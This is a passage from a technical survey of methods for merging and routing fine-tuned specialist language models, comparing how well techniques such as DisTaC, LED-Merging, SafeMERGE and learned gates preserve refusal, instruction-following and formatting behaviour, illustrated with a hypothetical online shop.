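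To create a size mismatch, Yoshida and colleagues trained eight image specialists and used a learning rate ten times higher for one of them, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. On average, this cut the accuracy of a TIES merge from 74.0% to 59.1%. Shrinking the long vector to the average length of the others recovered only a little of the loss.

To restore what the specialist loses when its vector shrinks, their full method, DisTaC, adds a repair step:

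1. Shrink the long task vector to the target length.
2. Train the shrunken specialist to reproduce the original specialist's output probabilities on unlabelled inputs.
3. During that training, penalise movement away from the shrunken starting point, so that the vector stays short.

With DisTaC, the TIES merge reached 73.1%, almost as good as the merge without a mismatch. DisTaC took 500 training steps, which ran in about three seconds on two data-centre graphics cards for the smaller image model.

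DisTaC also worked on Llama-2-7B with four language classification tasks, but it helped task arithmetic more than TIES. A size mismatch cut the accuracy of task arithmetic from 75.9% to 55.3%, and DisTaC restored it to 75.0%. For TIES, the mismatch cut accuracy from 58.3% to 40.6%, and DisTaC raised it only to 44.0%.

Raising the learning rate changes what a specialist learns as well as the length of its task vector, so length may not account for all of the damage in these experiments or in the equal-data rerun. These experiments also didn't involve refusals or free-form answers.

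The shop could try DisTaC on its refusal specialist, but it should check refusals again before merging. Even if the specialists' changes were matched in length, an equal-weight average would halve each one. If that halving destroys a behaviour, the shop would also need to increase the merging coefficients.

### Keeping specialists off the same weights

LED-Merging is designed to prevent specialists from changing the same important weights. Its three steps are location, election and disjoint merging.

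In the location step, Ma and colleagues run examples of each task through the base model and the specialist. They score each weight by

importance = average of |weight × gradient of the loss|

Each weight's score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. The election step selects weights that score highly in both the base model and the specialist. The disjoint step then drops any weight selected for more than one specialist. The merge applies each specialist's changes only to the weights still selected for it.

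The last step made a large difference in a merge of Mistral-7B-Instruct with a maths specialist. The table shows compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful requests complied with (%) | Maths problems correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 54.8 | 50.2 |
| Maths specialist | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| Merge without the disjoint step | 63.0 | 72.9 |
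| Full LED-Merging | 16.0 | 50.3 |

The disjoint step cut harmful compliance from 63.0% to 16.0%, but maths accuracy fell almost exactly to the general model's level, so the full method lost nearly all of the maths specialist's improvement.

The method did better when it combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a code specialist. The merged model complied with 14.8% of harmful requests, fewer than either original model, and solved 47.2% of the problems on a coding test, compared with 33.6% for the code specialist. Model Stock, an existing merging method, came close on both measures, with 17.3% and 47.0%.

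Ma and colleagues don't report over-refusal, so it isn't clear how much of the safety improvement came from refusing more requests in general. The model that solved half of the maths problems wasn't refusing everything, but maths problems rarely look dangerous, so we can't tell from its score whether it would refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Repairing only some layers

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) try to restore them without losing the new skill. They train one LoRA adapter on the task and another on harmful prompts with safe answers, then blend the two only in layers where the task adapter seems to have moved away from safe behaviour.

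To find those layers, they compare an unaligned model with its aligned chat version. For each layer, they calculate

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine between Δ(task) and CΔ(task)

V is the change that alignment training made, and Δ(task) is the change from the task adapter. Multiplying by C emphasises the output directions that alignment training changed most. A low ρ means that the task adapter mostly uses other directions. If ρ is below a chosen threshold, the method replaces the task adapter's change in that layer with

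αΔ(task) + (1 − α)Δ(safe)

Otherwise, it leaves the layer alone.

Maths training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's GSM8K accuracy from 22.7% to 27.4%, but also raised its rate of harmful replies on the DirectHarm test from 5.0% to 27.8%. SafeMERGE reduced harmful replies to 7.5% and kept accuracy at 27.0%, preserving 91% of the maths gain. On medical questions, it preserved 98% of the gain and reduced harmful replies from 12.5% to 8.1%.

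Djuhera and colleagues also compared SafeMERGE with SafeInstruct, a form of mixed training that adds safety examples to the task's training data. For Llama's maths model, SafeInstruct matched SafeMERGE on DirectHarm and was one point less accurate at maths. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the maths scores were almost equal, but the SafeMERGE model gave harmful replies to 8.2% of DirectHarm prompts and the SafeInstruct model to 13.7%.

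This design suits a team whose format specialist works but has weakened refusals, because it leaves many of the format changes alone. But V contains everything that alignment training changed, including how the model follows instructions, so a low ρ can reflect changes other than lost safety. Djuhera and colleagues didn't test general instruction following or report over-refusal, so the team would need to check both.

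### Protecting a format during the merge

Huang and colleagues' solution to the missing markers is to remove the parts of the instruction-tuned model's changes that affect the reasoning format. They run 150 reasoning examples through the reasoning model and record the inputs to each weight matrix at the markers. If H is a matrix with those inputs as its columns, H⁺ is its pseudoinverse and I is the identity matrix, the adjusted change is

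Δ′ = Δ(I − HH⁺)

This guarantees that Δ′h = 0 for every recorded input h. For example, suppose the only recorded input is (1, 0) and one row of the change is (0.3, 0.5). The adjusted row is (0, 0.5), which has no effect on (1, 0) but keeps its full effect on (0, 1).

The guarantee applies to each matrix separately and only to the recorded inputs. In the full network, changes at other tokens can still affect the markers through attention, so the protection is approximate. None of the merged model's IFEval answers was missing the closing marker, so the protection was enough in practice.

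A second step strengthens the remaining changes in attention heads that attend to the instruction while the model writes the parts of the answer the instruction controls, and limits the changes in heads that attend to the instruction where it is irrelevant.

On IFEval, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.5, task arithmetic 60.4 and RAIN-Merging 63.2. The instruction-tuned model scored 70.4, so RAIN-Merging closed about half of the gap between the two original models. RAIN-Merging also raised the reasoning model's average maths score from 64.8 to 68.8. Huang and colleagues used 365 IFEval-based examples to set the strengths in the second step, which may have inflated the IFEval result somewhat, but scores also rose on three other instruction-following tests.

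The shop could adapt the projection to protect the start of a JSON object or the opening words of a refusal. Nobody seems to have tested this, and protecting the opening words wouldn't guarantee that the model refuses the right requests.

Huang and colleagues also tested both skills together, using maths problems with checkable instructions about the answer. The reasoning model got both the maths and the instructions right on 12.6% of the problems, and the merged model did so on 20.5%. But the instruction-tuned model alone scored 19.8%, so on this test switching to it would have given nearly all of the improvement without merging.

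## How should specialists be trained so that their behaviour survives?

DisTaC, LED-Merging and SafeMERGE are all meant to preserve the behaviour of specialists that have already been trained. A developer who hasn't trained the specialists yet can also change how long each one trains, what data it trains on, and whether it learns from examples or rewards.

### How long to train

Developers usually stop training a specialist when its loss on held-out examples is lowest. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested whether this is also the best point for merging. They trained LoRA adapters for maths, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved versions of each adapter at between 0.25 and 5 times the number of steps it took to reach its lowest held-out loss. They then merged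 all five adapters from the same relative point.

The table shows the percentage of HarmBench's harmful requests that the merged models refused. "1×" is the point of lowest validation loss.

| Model and merge | 0.25× | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, average | 24.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 4B, task arithmetic | 49.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| 4B, TIES | 51.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| 4B, DARE-TIES | 50.0 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
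| 2B, average | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 2B, TIES | 35.0 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| 2B, DARE-TIES | 34.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 45.5 |

At 4B, the refusal rate never exceeded 25.5% with averaging but reached 68.5% with TIES when the adapters were trained three times as long as usual. At 2B, however, the same extra training more than halved the TIES merge's refusal rate. At 0.8B, no merge had a refusal rate above 24%, and training length made no consistent difference.

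Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how often the base models or the safety specialists refused, so nobody can calculate retention from these results. TIES kept almost all of the 4B safety specialist's refusal behaviour if that specialist refused 70% of the requests, but lost much of it if the specialist refused 95%. Kozodoi and colleagues didn't test over-refusal either.

They explain the results with a standard breakdown of the error of an average of M models:

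error = bias² + variance / M + covariance × (M − 1) / M

Bias is how far the models' average prediction is from the truth, variance is how much individual predictions differ, and covariance is how much the models' errors coincide. In their measurements, longer training lowered bias but raised variance and covariance. They argue that TIES and DARE-TIES filter out small and conflicting weight changes, which reduces variance and covariance but keeps the lower bias. They compare this to a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each overfit.

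The comparison is imperfect, because a random forest reduces variance by plain averaging, which did worst here with long training. The trees in a forest also all do the same task, while only one of the five adapters had learned to refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis.

Part of TIES's lead may come from making larger changes to the weights rather than from resolving conflicts. Averaging five adapters shrinks each one's changes to a fifth, while TIES divides only by the number of changes it keeps for each weight. The model merged with task arithmetic, which doesn't resolve conflicts but had a tuned scaling coefficient, also refused far more than the plain average.

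At 4B, longer training improved instruction following as well as refusal. The base model scored 30.9 on IFEval and the instruction specialist 44.0, while the TIES merge scored 36.6 at 1× (44% retention) and 51.6 at 5×. At 2B, the TIES merge got its best IFEval score, 35.7, at 3×, where it also refused the fewest harmful requests, so a developer who chose the training length by IFEval alone would have picked the least safe of the eight versions.

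Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training for two to five times the usual length and merging with TIES or DARE-TIES. Their accuracy results don't clearly support this. At the usual length, the 4B task arithmetic merge averaged 58.2 on the four skills other than safety, compared with 51.1 for TIES. When they took the best training length for each skill separately, task arithmetic still led by 62.3 to 59.8, though no single merged model achieved either average.

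In earlier experiments, overtraining hurt TIES most. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, merged LoRA adapters for eight image tasks. The TIES merge's accuracy fell from 66.9% with adapters trained for 128 steps to 50.7% with adapters trained for 2,048 steps, even though the adapters themselves had improved by about a point. On seven language tasks, TIES lost 9.9 points.

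Horoi and colleagues blame memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of training examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 image models per dataset, leaving out different examples each time. Including one of the hardest examples in training raised the model's confidence in the right answer for that example by 0.21 at step 256 and 0.45 at step 2,048. For easy examples, the effect never exceeded 0.01. Merging destroyed much of what the models had memorised. More than half of the examples that the specialists got right and the merged model got wrong came from the hardest 30%.

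This is worrying for the shop because its most important refusals may be its hardest examples. A request to redirect someone else's order looks harmless, so the refusal specialist might learn to decline it late in training and lose that ability first in a merge. Removing hard examples wouldn't solve this, since Horoi and colleagues found that it made the merges worse.

Fully fine-tuned language models merged better when their training stopped early, once validation accuracy hadn't improved for three checks in a row. This happened after 269 steps on average. The TIES merge of these models scored 77.0%, compared with 72.2% when they were trained for 2,048 steps, and stopping early lowered the specialists' own scores by less than a point.

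There is also a theoretical reason to stop early. *Model Merging* points out that a specialist's first epoch, if it consists of one step on all the data, produces a task vector of −ηg, where g is the gradient of its loss at the base and η is the learning rate. Adding two such vectors gives −η(g₁ + g₂), which is exactly the step that mixed training would take. The match breaks down at the second step. If H₁ and H₂ are the matrices of second derivatives, mixed training's total change now includes an extra term of approximately

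η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)

This term describes how learning one task changes what the model should do next for the other, and training a specialist alone leaves it out.

The disagreement about TIES probably comes from differences between the experiments. Horoi and colleagues used smaller models and adapters of rank 8, and found that overtraining does less harm at higher ranks. Kozodoi and colleagues used rank 16 and a constant learning rate. The shop can avoid guessing by saving several versions of each specialist during training and merging each set. This requires extra evaluation but no extra training.

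### Adding some of the other categories' data

Most of the specialists so far were hard specialists, trained on only one category. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared hard specialists with soft specialists, which get 70% of their data from one category and 30% from another.

They first merged maths and code specialists based on Qwen3-4B. With hard specialists, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 85% to below 50% as the code specialist's share of the merge rose. With soft specialists, performance on both maths and code stayed strong across a wide range of shares.

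The drop is weaker evidence against hard specialists than it seems, because the hard code specialist scored only 54% on maths by itself, so giving it more weight was bound to lower the merged model's score. When Kim and colleagues merged hard maths, code and instruction specialists and searched for the best weights, the linear merge scored 83.1% on maths, close to the maths specialist's 84.4%. Soft specialists made the choice of weights less critical, but a well-tuned merge of hard specialists could still keep their maths skill.

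In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues found a problem that may matter more to the shop. They trained one specialist to give short, direct answers and another to reason at length first. The merged model was meant to switch between these modes according to the prompt. With hard specialists, the length of its answers depended mostly on which specialist had more weight rather than on the prompt, so answers were long in both modes or short in both. With soft specialists, the answers still differed between the two modes.

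A likely reason is that a hard specialist is never trained on prompts that call for the other mode, so it can succeed by always reasoning at length, without learning to follow the instruction. The same could happen if the shop's format specialist trained only on JSON and its other specialists only on prose. Even before merging, the format specialist would not have needed to learn to check whether the customer's software had requested JSON.

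Kim and colleagues' full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, chooses each specialist's data mixture over several rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Train one specialist per category from the current shared model. In the first round these are hard specialists.
2. Merge them with many different sets of weights and test each merge on every category. A search algorithm uses the results so far to suggest promising weights.
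3. Make the merge with the best average score the shared model for the next round.
4. For each category, find the merge that does best on that category without letting the others fall below a set threshold. Use its weights to set that specialist's next data mixture.

If p(ℓ) is the current mixture of specialist ℓ, and αₖ(ℓ) is that specialist's weight in the best merge for category k, then

next mixture for k = αₖ(1) p(1) + αₖ(2) p(2) + … 

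For example, suppose the shop's best merge for format in the first round is 10% verification, 20% refusal and 70% format. All the specialists were hard, so the format specialist's second-round data has the same proportions. Suppose the other two specialists train in the second round on 80% of their own category and 10% of each of the others. If the best format merge in that round gives the format specialist 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, the next format mixture is 17% verification, 25% refusal and 58% format. Each new mixture is a blend of the old ones, so the specialists' data tends to become more alike.

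The method relies on an approximation from *MergeMix* that merging specialists in some proportion has roughly the same effect as training on their data in that proportion. The approximation works best when training changes the weights only a little, which is one reason to restart from a shared model every round.

Mixture-Trained Merging had the highest average score on both main test models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. Training the soft specialists over several rounds instead of one helped most on tests like IFEval. On MATH-500, however, the multi-round Qwen model scored 82.4%, slightly below the tuned linear merge of hard specialists.

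Kim and colleagues also reused the mixtures and merging weights they had found for Qwen3-4B on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They compared the result with an equal merge of hard specialists and with one model trained on equal amounts of each category.

| Method | MATH-500 | MBPP+ (code) | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal merge | 37.0 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| Equal mix | 32.4 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
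| Mixture-Trained Merging | 32.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 |

Plain mixing beat plain merging by six points on IFEval, the test closest to format, but scored lower on maths and code. Mixture-Trained Merging improved on plain mixing by only 2.3 points on IFEval, so most of its advantage came from code. Plain mixing also preserved the two answer modes in OLMo-7B, so a developer doesn't need specialists to avoid that kind of collapse.

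Kim and colleagues estimate that the multi-round method needs 70% to 75% as much training as training the hard specialists in full, because each round can be short. That figure excludes evaluation, though, and the search has to test many merges on every category in every round.

The larger drawback of soft specialists is that teams can't train them independently. Each one needs data from the other categories, so the shop's outside contractors would need refusal examples that may contain real account records. Teams would also have to finish each round together, and changing the refusal data would mean retraining the format specialist. The shop could instead share a small set of invented refusals, which would protect customers but might teach a slightly different behaviour.

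None of these experiments included refusal or verification. Aakanksha and colleagues merged language specialists that had all seen safety data, and their result gives some support to the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues' specialists also shared most of their data but still merged badly. However, their shared data was general and didn't include examples of the other specialists' skills. If the shop uses soft specialists, the 30% should therefore include real examples of the other behaviours, such as refusals inside JSON.

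### Learning from examples or from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn high rewards more likely. Researchers disagree about whether specialists trained this way are easier or harder to merge than supervised ones.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that models trained with reinforcement learning are harder to merge than supervised ones. They merged pairs of public 7-billion-parameter maths models and compared each linear merge's score with the average of its two parents' scores. The merge of a supervised pair scored 7.7 points above that average on GSM8K and 13.4 points above it on MATH, a harder test. The merges of three reinforcement-learning pairs scored between 2.8 and 18.0 points below it.

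They attribute this to sparse weight changes. At ordinary numerical precision, reinforcement learning left 47% to 86% of the weights in the 7B models practically unchanged, and different models' changes were almost perpendicular. They argue that each model finds its own fragile shortcut, which merging disrupts. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) similarly argues that existing merging methods are poorly suited to task vectors from reinforcement learning, based on models trained for coding, tool use and remembering information across long inputs.

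The supervised pair's gain on MATH is misleading, however. The base model and one parent both scored 71.5, the other parent scored 45.5 and the merge scored 71.9, so merging only undid the weaker parent's loss. The losses in the reinforcement-learning pairs are more serious. One merge scored 63.0 on MATH, although its parents scored 72.5 and 80.1 and their base scored 71.5. If the parents' improvements had only cancelled out, the merge should have scored about as well as the base, so something else must have lowered its score. Formatting errors might explain part of the loss, because the test extracts a final answer from the model's text.

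Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Enough is as good as a feast* and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained supervised and reinforcement-learning specialists from the same Llama-3.1-8B base on the same five tasks, then merged them in pairs. With TIES, the supervised specialists lost 19% of their scores on average and the reinforcement-learning specialists lost 7.1%. On instruction following, the supervised specialist fell from 63.9 to 47.5, while the reinforcement-learning specialist stayed at 90.0. The percentage losses are calculated without subtracting the base model's score, so they aren't retention figures.

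The advantage was smaller with plain averaging, where the losses were 22% and 17%. It appeared with all three reinforcement-learning algorithms tested, and with base models of 3 and 24 billion parameters. Random changes as large as those made by merging did little harm to either kind of specialist, which suggests that real conflicts harmed the supervised specialists, not just sensitivity to any disturbance.

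Ren and colleagues give three reasons. First, a model's own answers are already likely under its current weights, so learning from them requires smaller changes. On maths, the task vector had a length of 6.5 after supervised training, 2.36 after supervised training on the model's own successful answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning.

Second, reinforcement learning slows down as the model succeeds. The update depends on an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of the advantage is

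p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.095 when it succeeds 95% of the time. Supervised training keeps pushing the model towards the example answer even after it has learned the behaviour. Third, reinforcement learning also uses failed answers, which Ren and colleagues argue makes the updates less biased.

Ren and colleagues' experiment is the better guide for the shop, because Wu, Li and colleagues compared public models with different training histories and acknowledge that matched pairs are hard to find. Wu, Li and colleagues also mostly combined two models that had learned the same skill, whereas Ren and colleagues combined different skills. But different skills don't guarantee a safe merge. When Wu, Li and colleagues merged a small maths model with a code model, the linear merge scored 15.2% on a coding test, down from the code model's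 36.6%, even though only 1.9% of the weights had conflicting changes.

The proposed fix estimates how sensitive each specialist's answers are to each conflicting weight and keeps the more sensitive specialist's change. This raised the coding score to 30.9%.

In a larger experiment, a good average again hid a loss in instruction following. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five reinforcement-learning specialists from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and added their task vectors with a coefficient of 0.6. They also trained a mixed model on all five skills in one reinforcement-learning run.

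| Test | Base | Specialist | Merge | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 |
| IFEval | 83.8 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 |
| IFBench | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| Average of eight tests | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 |

The merged model nearly matched the specialists on average and beat the maths specialist on maths, but it kept only 57% of the instruction-following specialist's gain on IFBench. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that maths, science and code training helped one another, so the merged model could gain on maths from three specialists. Instruction following got no such help, and the merge coefficient scaled its specialist's change down to 60%. This can't be the whole explanation, because tool use was also nearly unrelated to the other skills and kept 95% of its gain.

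Mixed training retained even less than merging on both instruction tests. At 8 billion parameters, however, it did slightly better on IFBench but kept only 11% of the IFEval gain, compared with 77% for the merge. Merging reinforcement-learning specialists may therefore work better for format than the supervised comparisons suggested.

Refusal is hard to reward automatically, so the shop could instead sample several replies from its base model, have reviewers select the good ones, and use supervised training on those. If specialists are easy to merge because training changed them only slightly, this should capture some of the benefit.

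### Predicting whether specialists will merge

Several research groups have tried to predict how well specialists will merge from the specialists themselves. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) defines an adapter's mergeability as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen partners. In its experiments, adapters merged best when the base model could already partly do the task. The size of the weight changes was a poor predictor, although the worst-merging adapters in one collection had unusually large changes.

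In that collection of 81 tasks, the measure is biased towards this conclusion, because if the base model already scores 90% on a task, a merge can score 90% without keeping anything the adapter learned. Rahamim and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem by using only questions that the base model had answered wrongly. They trained a separate adapter to correct each answer, and the corrections survived merging more often when the base model had come close to the right answer.

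This may help explain why Choudhary and colleagues' merges lost harm grading, since their base model almost never gave a correct label. The shop could start by testing its base model on all three behaviours. If the model often produces valid JSON but rarely checks the returns policy, verification is probably more likely than formatting to be lost in a merge.

Rahamim and colleagues also conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the adapter, not on its partners. Adapters that had survived every previous merge continued to do well with new partners, whether or not those partners merged well. But adapters selected this way are the least likely to reveal a bad combination.

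Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute this conclusion. They merged all 190 pairs of 20 image classifiers with five methods and tried to predict the results from 28 measurements. Success depended on both the partner and the merging method. The most consistent warning sign was a large difference between the two models' loss gradients, which a developer can estimate from ten examples per task. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.45 to 0.70, explaining roughly 20% to 49% of the variation. Such predictions could help rank candidate pairs, but they aren't accurate enough to approve a merge. They also may not carry over to language models, where Zhu, Li and Cai found that summaries of the weights failed to predict interactions.

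*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict how well an adapter will merge from the first 10% of its training. The results come from a synthetic simulator and small pilot runs, so they aren't evidence that the method works on real specialists. The paper's measures are still useful. It measures retention separately in each direction, because a format specialist might damage refusal even if the refusal specialist doesn't damage format. It also reports the lowest retention on any task alongside the average, which would have revealed the loss of harm grading in Choudhary and colleagues' merges.

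Once the specialists exist, a trial merge is more reliable than any of these predictors and needs no training. The shop could also merge early versions to look for problems before training finishes, but a good result wouldn't guarantee a good final merge. In Kozodoi and colleagues' 2B model, the TIES merge refused 35% of harmful requests after the shortest training and 16.5% after twelve times as much.

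## Does routing between specialists avoid the losses of merging?

Routing keeps the specialists' weights separate, so their weight changes can't cancel each other out, and the developer doesn't need to predict whether the specialists will merge. A small trained component called a gate, or router, sets how much each specialist contributes to a reply. But the gate can select the wrong specialist, and the developer has to store all the specialists and sometimes run them all at once.

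### How a gate works

The simplest gate is a matrix W with one row per specialist. It works in three steps:

1. The model represents the text so far as a vector, h.
2. The gate computes Wh, which gives each specialist a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights g₁ … gₙ that sum to 1.
3. With hard selection, the model uses only the specialist with the largest weight. With soft selection, it blends the specialists in proportion to their weights.

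A per-prompt gate does this once and keeps the result for the whole reply. A per-token gate does it again before every token.

Some soft gates blend the specialists' internal layers. Others blend their final scores for the next token, as Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, does:

score(token) = g₁ score₁(token) + … + gₙ scoreₙ(token)

Suppose the shop's software needs JSON and a customer asks for a neighbour's address. For the first token, the format specialist might score "{" at 4 and "I" at 0, while the refusal specialist scores "{" at 0 and "I" at 5. Weighting the specialists equally gives "{" a score of 2 and "I" a score of 2.5. If these were the only options, the reply would start with "I" 62% of the time and break the software. Giving the format specialist a weight of 0.6 changes the scores to 2.4 and 2, which makes "{" more likely than "I".

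To train a gate, the developer usually freezes the specialists and trains only W, on examples from every category. Kumaresan used 500 training steps, and Morrison and colleagues found that 5% of their supervised fine-tuning data was enough. However, this requires collecting examples from all the categories in one place, which the shop may not be allowed to do.

Hard per-prompt selection runs only one specialist at a time, and the others can be stored as LoRA adapters, which take little space. Kumaresan's gate instead runs three full models on every token, which tripled memory use and multiplied latency by 2.9 to 3.4.

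Running only the chosen specialist should have saved compute with little effect on the loss, since the gate gave one specialist more than 99% of the weight. But when Kumaresan tried this on the smallest model, the loss rose from 2.57 to 3.11, worse than the base model's 2.69. Kumaresan suggests that the other specialists' small contributions mattered. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that hard selection matched soft selection as long as all the specialists ran. The cause may be the way the shortcut was implemented.

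Morrison and colleagues also tried to reduce computation. Each layer of their model has five components, one from the original model and one from each specialist, and normally uses all five. With only two active per token, the model's safety score fell only slightly, from 94.0 to 91.9, but its maths score fell from 56.2 to 23.4. A developer who tested only refusal would have missed the drop in maths.

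### When specialists cover different topics

Morrison and colleagues also merged specialists and retrained a single model on all the data. The table covers safety and the two categories closest to format, which are tool use and chat.

| Model | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Tool-use specialist | 46.4 | 79.1 | 39.3 |
| Safety specialist | 21.1 | 94.6 | 38.1 |
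| Merged | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Routed | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retrained on all the data | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |

Routing kept 96% of the tool-use specialist's gain, while the merged model did worse than the starting model. On chat, however, routing did worst of the three combined models. Keeping the original model's component available to the gate wasn't enough to preserve the behaviour. Retraining did almost as well as routing on tool use and safety, and five points better on chat.

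The routed specialists had an extra stage of maths and code training that the merged and retrained models in the table did not. Merging specialists that had this extra training produced a model that barely worked.

Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*. They used ten LoRA adapters for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, each trained on a group of similar tasks, and tested on all 256 tasks. Routing again beat merging: learned routing had the lowest loss, followed by ensembling (averaging the adapters' output probabilities) and then merging. They merged the A and B matrices separately, which can work very badly, but multiplying each adapter's matrices together before merging gave similar results. They attribute this similarity to the adapters' shared initial values.

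A single adapter trained on all 256 tasks did even worse than the plain merge. Khan and colleagues found the opposite, with mixed training well ahead. The difference may be because one small adapter had too little capacity for so many tasks. Routing also has a drawback here, because the gates can have more parameters than the adapters themselves. Lotfi and colleagues measured loss on ordinary language tasks, so their ranking may not hold for refusal or verification.

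Kumaresan tried to predict when routing would be worthwhile. The prediction uses two quantities:

- Divergence is the percentage by which a specialist's loss on its own topic is lower than the base model's, averaged over the specialists.
- Gain is the percentage by which the routed model's loss, averaged over all topics, is lower than the best single specialist's.

A straight line fitted to six experiments gave

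gain = 0.82 × divergence − 2.72

Setting the gain to zero gives a break-even divergence of 2.72 / 0.82, or about 3.3%.

| Specialists | Divergence (%) | Predicted gain (%) | Actual gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two topics, Qwen-1.5B | 3.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Three topics, Pythia-6.9B | 8.7 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Three topics, Pythia-1B | 15.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Three topics, Pythia-410M | 15.7 | 10.1 | 7.7 |
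| Medical, legal and patent text | 18.5 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Three languages and code | 25.7 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Ten languages and ten topics (not used in the fit) | 15.7 | 10.1 | 16.7 |

The line explains 86% of the variation, but it is fitted to only six points, and the 95% interval for its slope is 0.35 to 1.28. The 21.8% gain excludes one of three runs, in which the gate sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist. Including it lowers the average to 16.6%. The formula failed when Kumaresan varied the length of training from 50 to 20,000 steps. With long training, divergence fell back towards zero, while the gain first rose and then fell.

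The best single specialist is also a weak baseline, because it was trained on only one topic. Routing lowered the loss by only 0.3% to 0.5% compared with a model trained on all three topics for the same total number of steps.

The 3.3% threshold probably isn't useful for behaviours. A few different words at the start of a refusal specialist's reply can change whether it discloses a customer's address, but may barely affect the specialist's average loss. Kumaresan's instruction and dialogue specialists, trained on very little data, were worse than the base model on their own categories. The gate still usually chose them for the right prompts, so the routed model inherited their faults.

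### When one reply needs several behaviours

A question about French law has a recognisable topic, but it might need verification, refusal and JSON all at once. Existing gates are also better suited to separating topics than behaviours. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *RARE* that routing in models already built from routed components depends much more on a prompt's topic than on whether the reply refuses or complies.

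The customer who wants a late refund and a neighbour's address, both answered in JSON, shows the problem. With hard per-prompt selection, the shop gets only one specialist:

- The verification specialist might correct the customer about the 14-day limit but disclose the address.
- The refusal specialist might protect the address but reply in prose and ignore the refund.
- The format specialist might return valid JSON that approves the refund and includes the address.

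These failures aren't certain, because the specialists keep some of the base model's other abilities. Still, the gate can't select all the training the reply needs. Soft selection uses every specialist but can weaken each one, as in the example with "{" and "I".

In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) blend helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty specialists with a soft gate. They test each property on its own benchmark, so their results don't show whether the blend can produce all three in one reply.

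A per-token gate could in principle produce the whole JSON reply. It would use the format specialist for the braces and field names, the verification specialist for `false` and the sentence about the 14-day limit, and the refusal specialist for the sentence about the address. The switch to the refusal specialist is the hardest, because it has to happen before any word of the refusal exists, or another specialist may start writing the address. The gate then has to switch back to the format specialist in time to close the JSON correctly.

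If every training example needs only one behaviour, the gate can do well by identifying the category from the prompt and never switching specialists. Kumaresan's gate switched about twice per prompt when prompts mixed topics, but the need for a refusal may not be visible in the text the way a change of topic is.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SplitThenMerge*, train a gate directly on this kind of switching. They divide legal and medical writing into six skills: structure, reasoning, recall, numeracy, expressive writing and summarisation. Structure is close to the shop's format category. Their method has four steps:

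1. A language model labels each part of every training answer with one skill.
2. It then writes questions and answers for each skill, and the team trains one LoRA adapter on each set.
3. A gate learns to predict the skill label of the next token.
4. The combined model uses the chosen skill's adapter and an always-active shared adapter in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The skill adapters' attention parts are merged with DARE-TIES, and the whole model gets ten more training steps.

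On Chinese court judgments, the method scored 31.6 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference text, compared with 22.1 for one large adapter. The same architecture without the separately trained specialists scored 28.6, so the specialists accounted for only 3.0 points of the 9.5-point improvement. They helped more with naming medications in hospital discharge notes, where they raised the score from 44.1 to 52.4. The large adapter scored 43.8.

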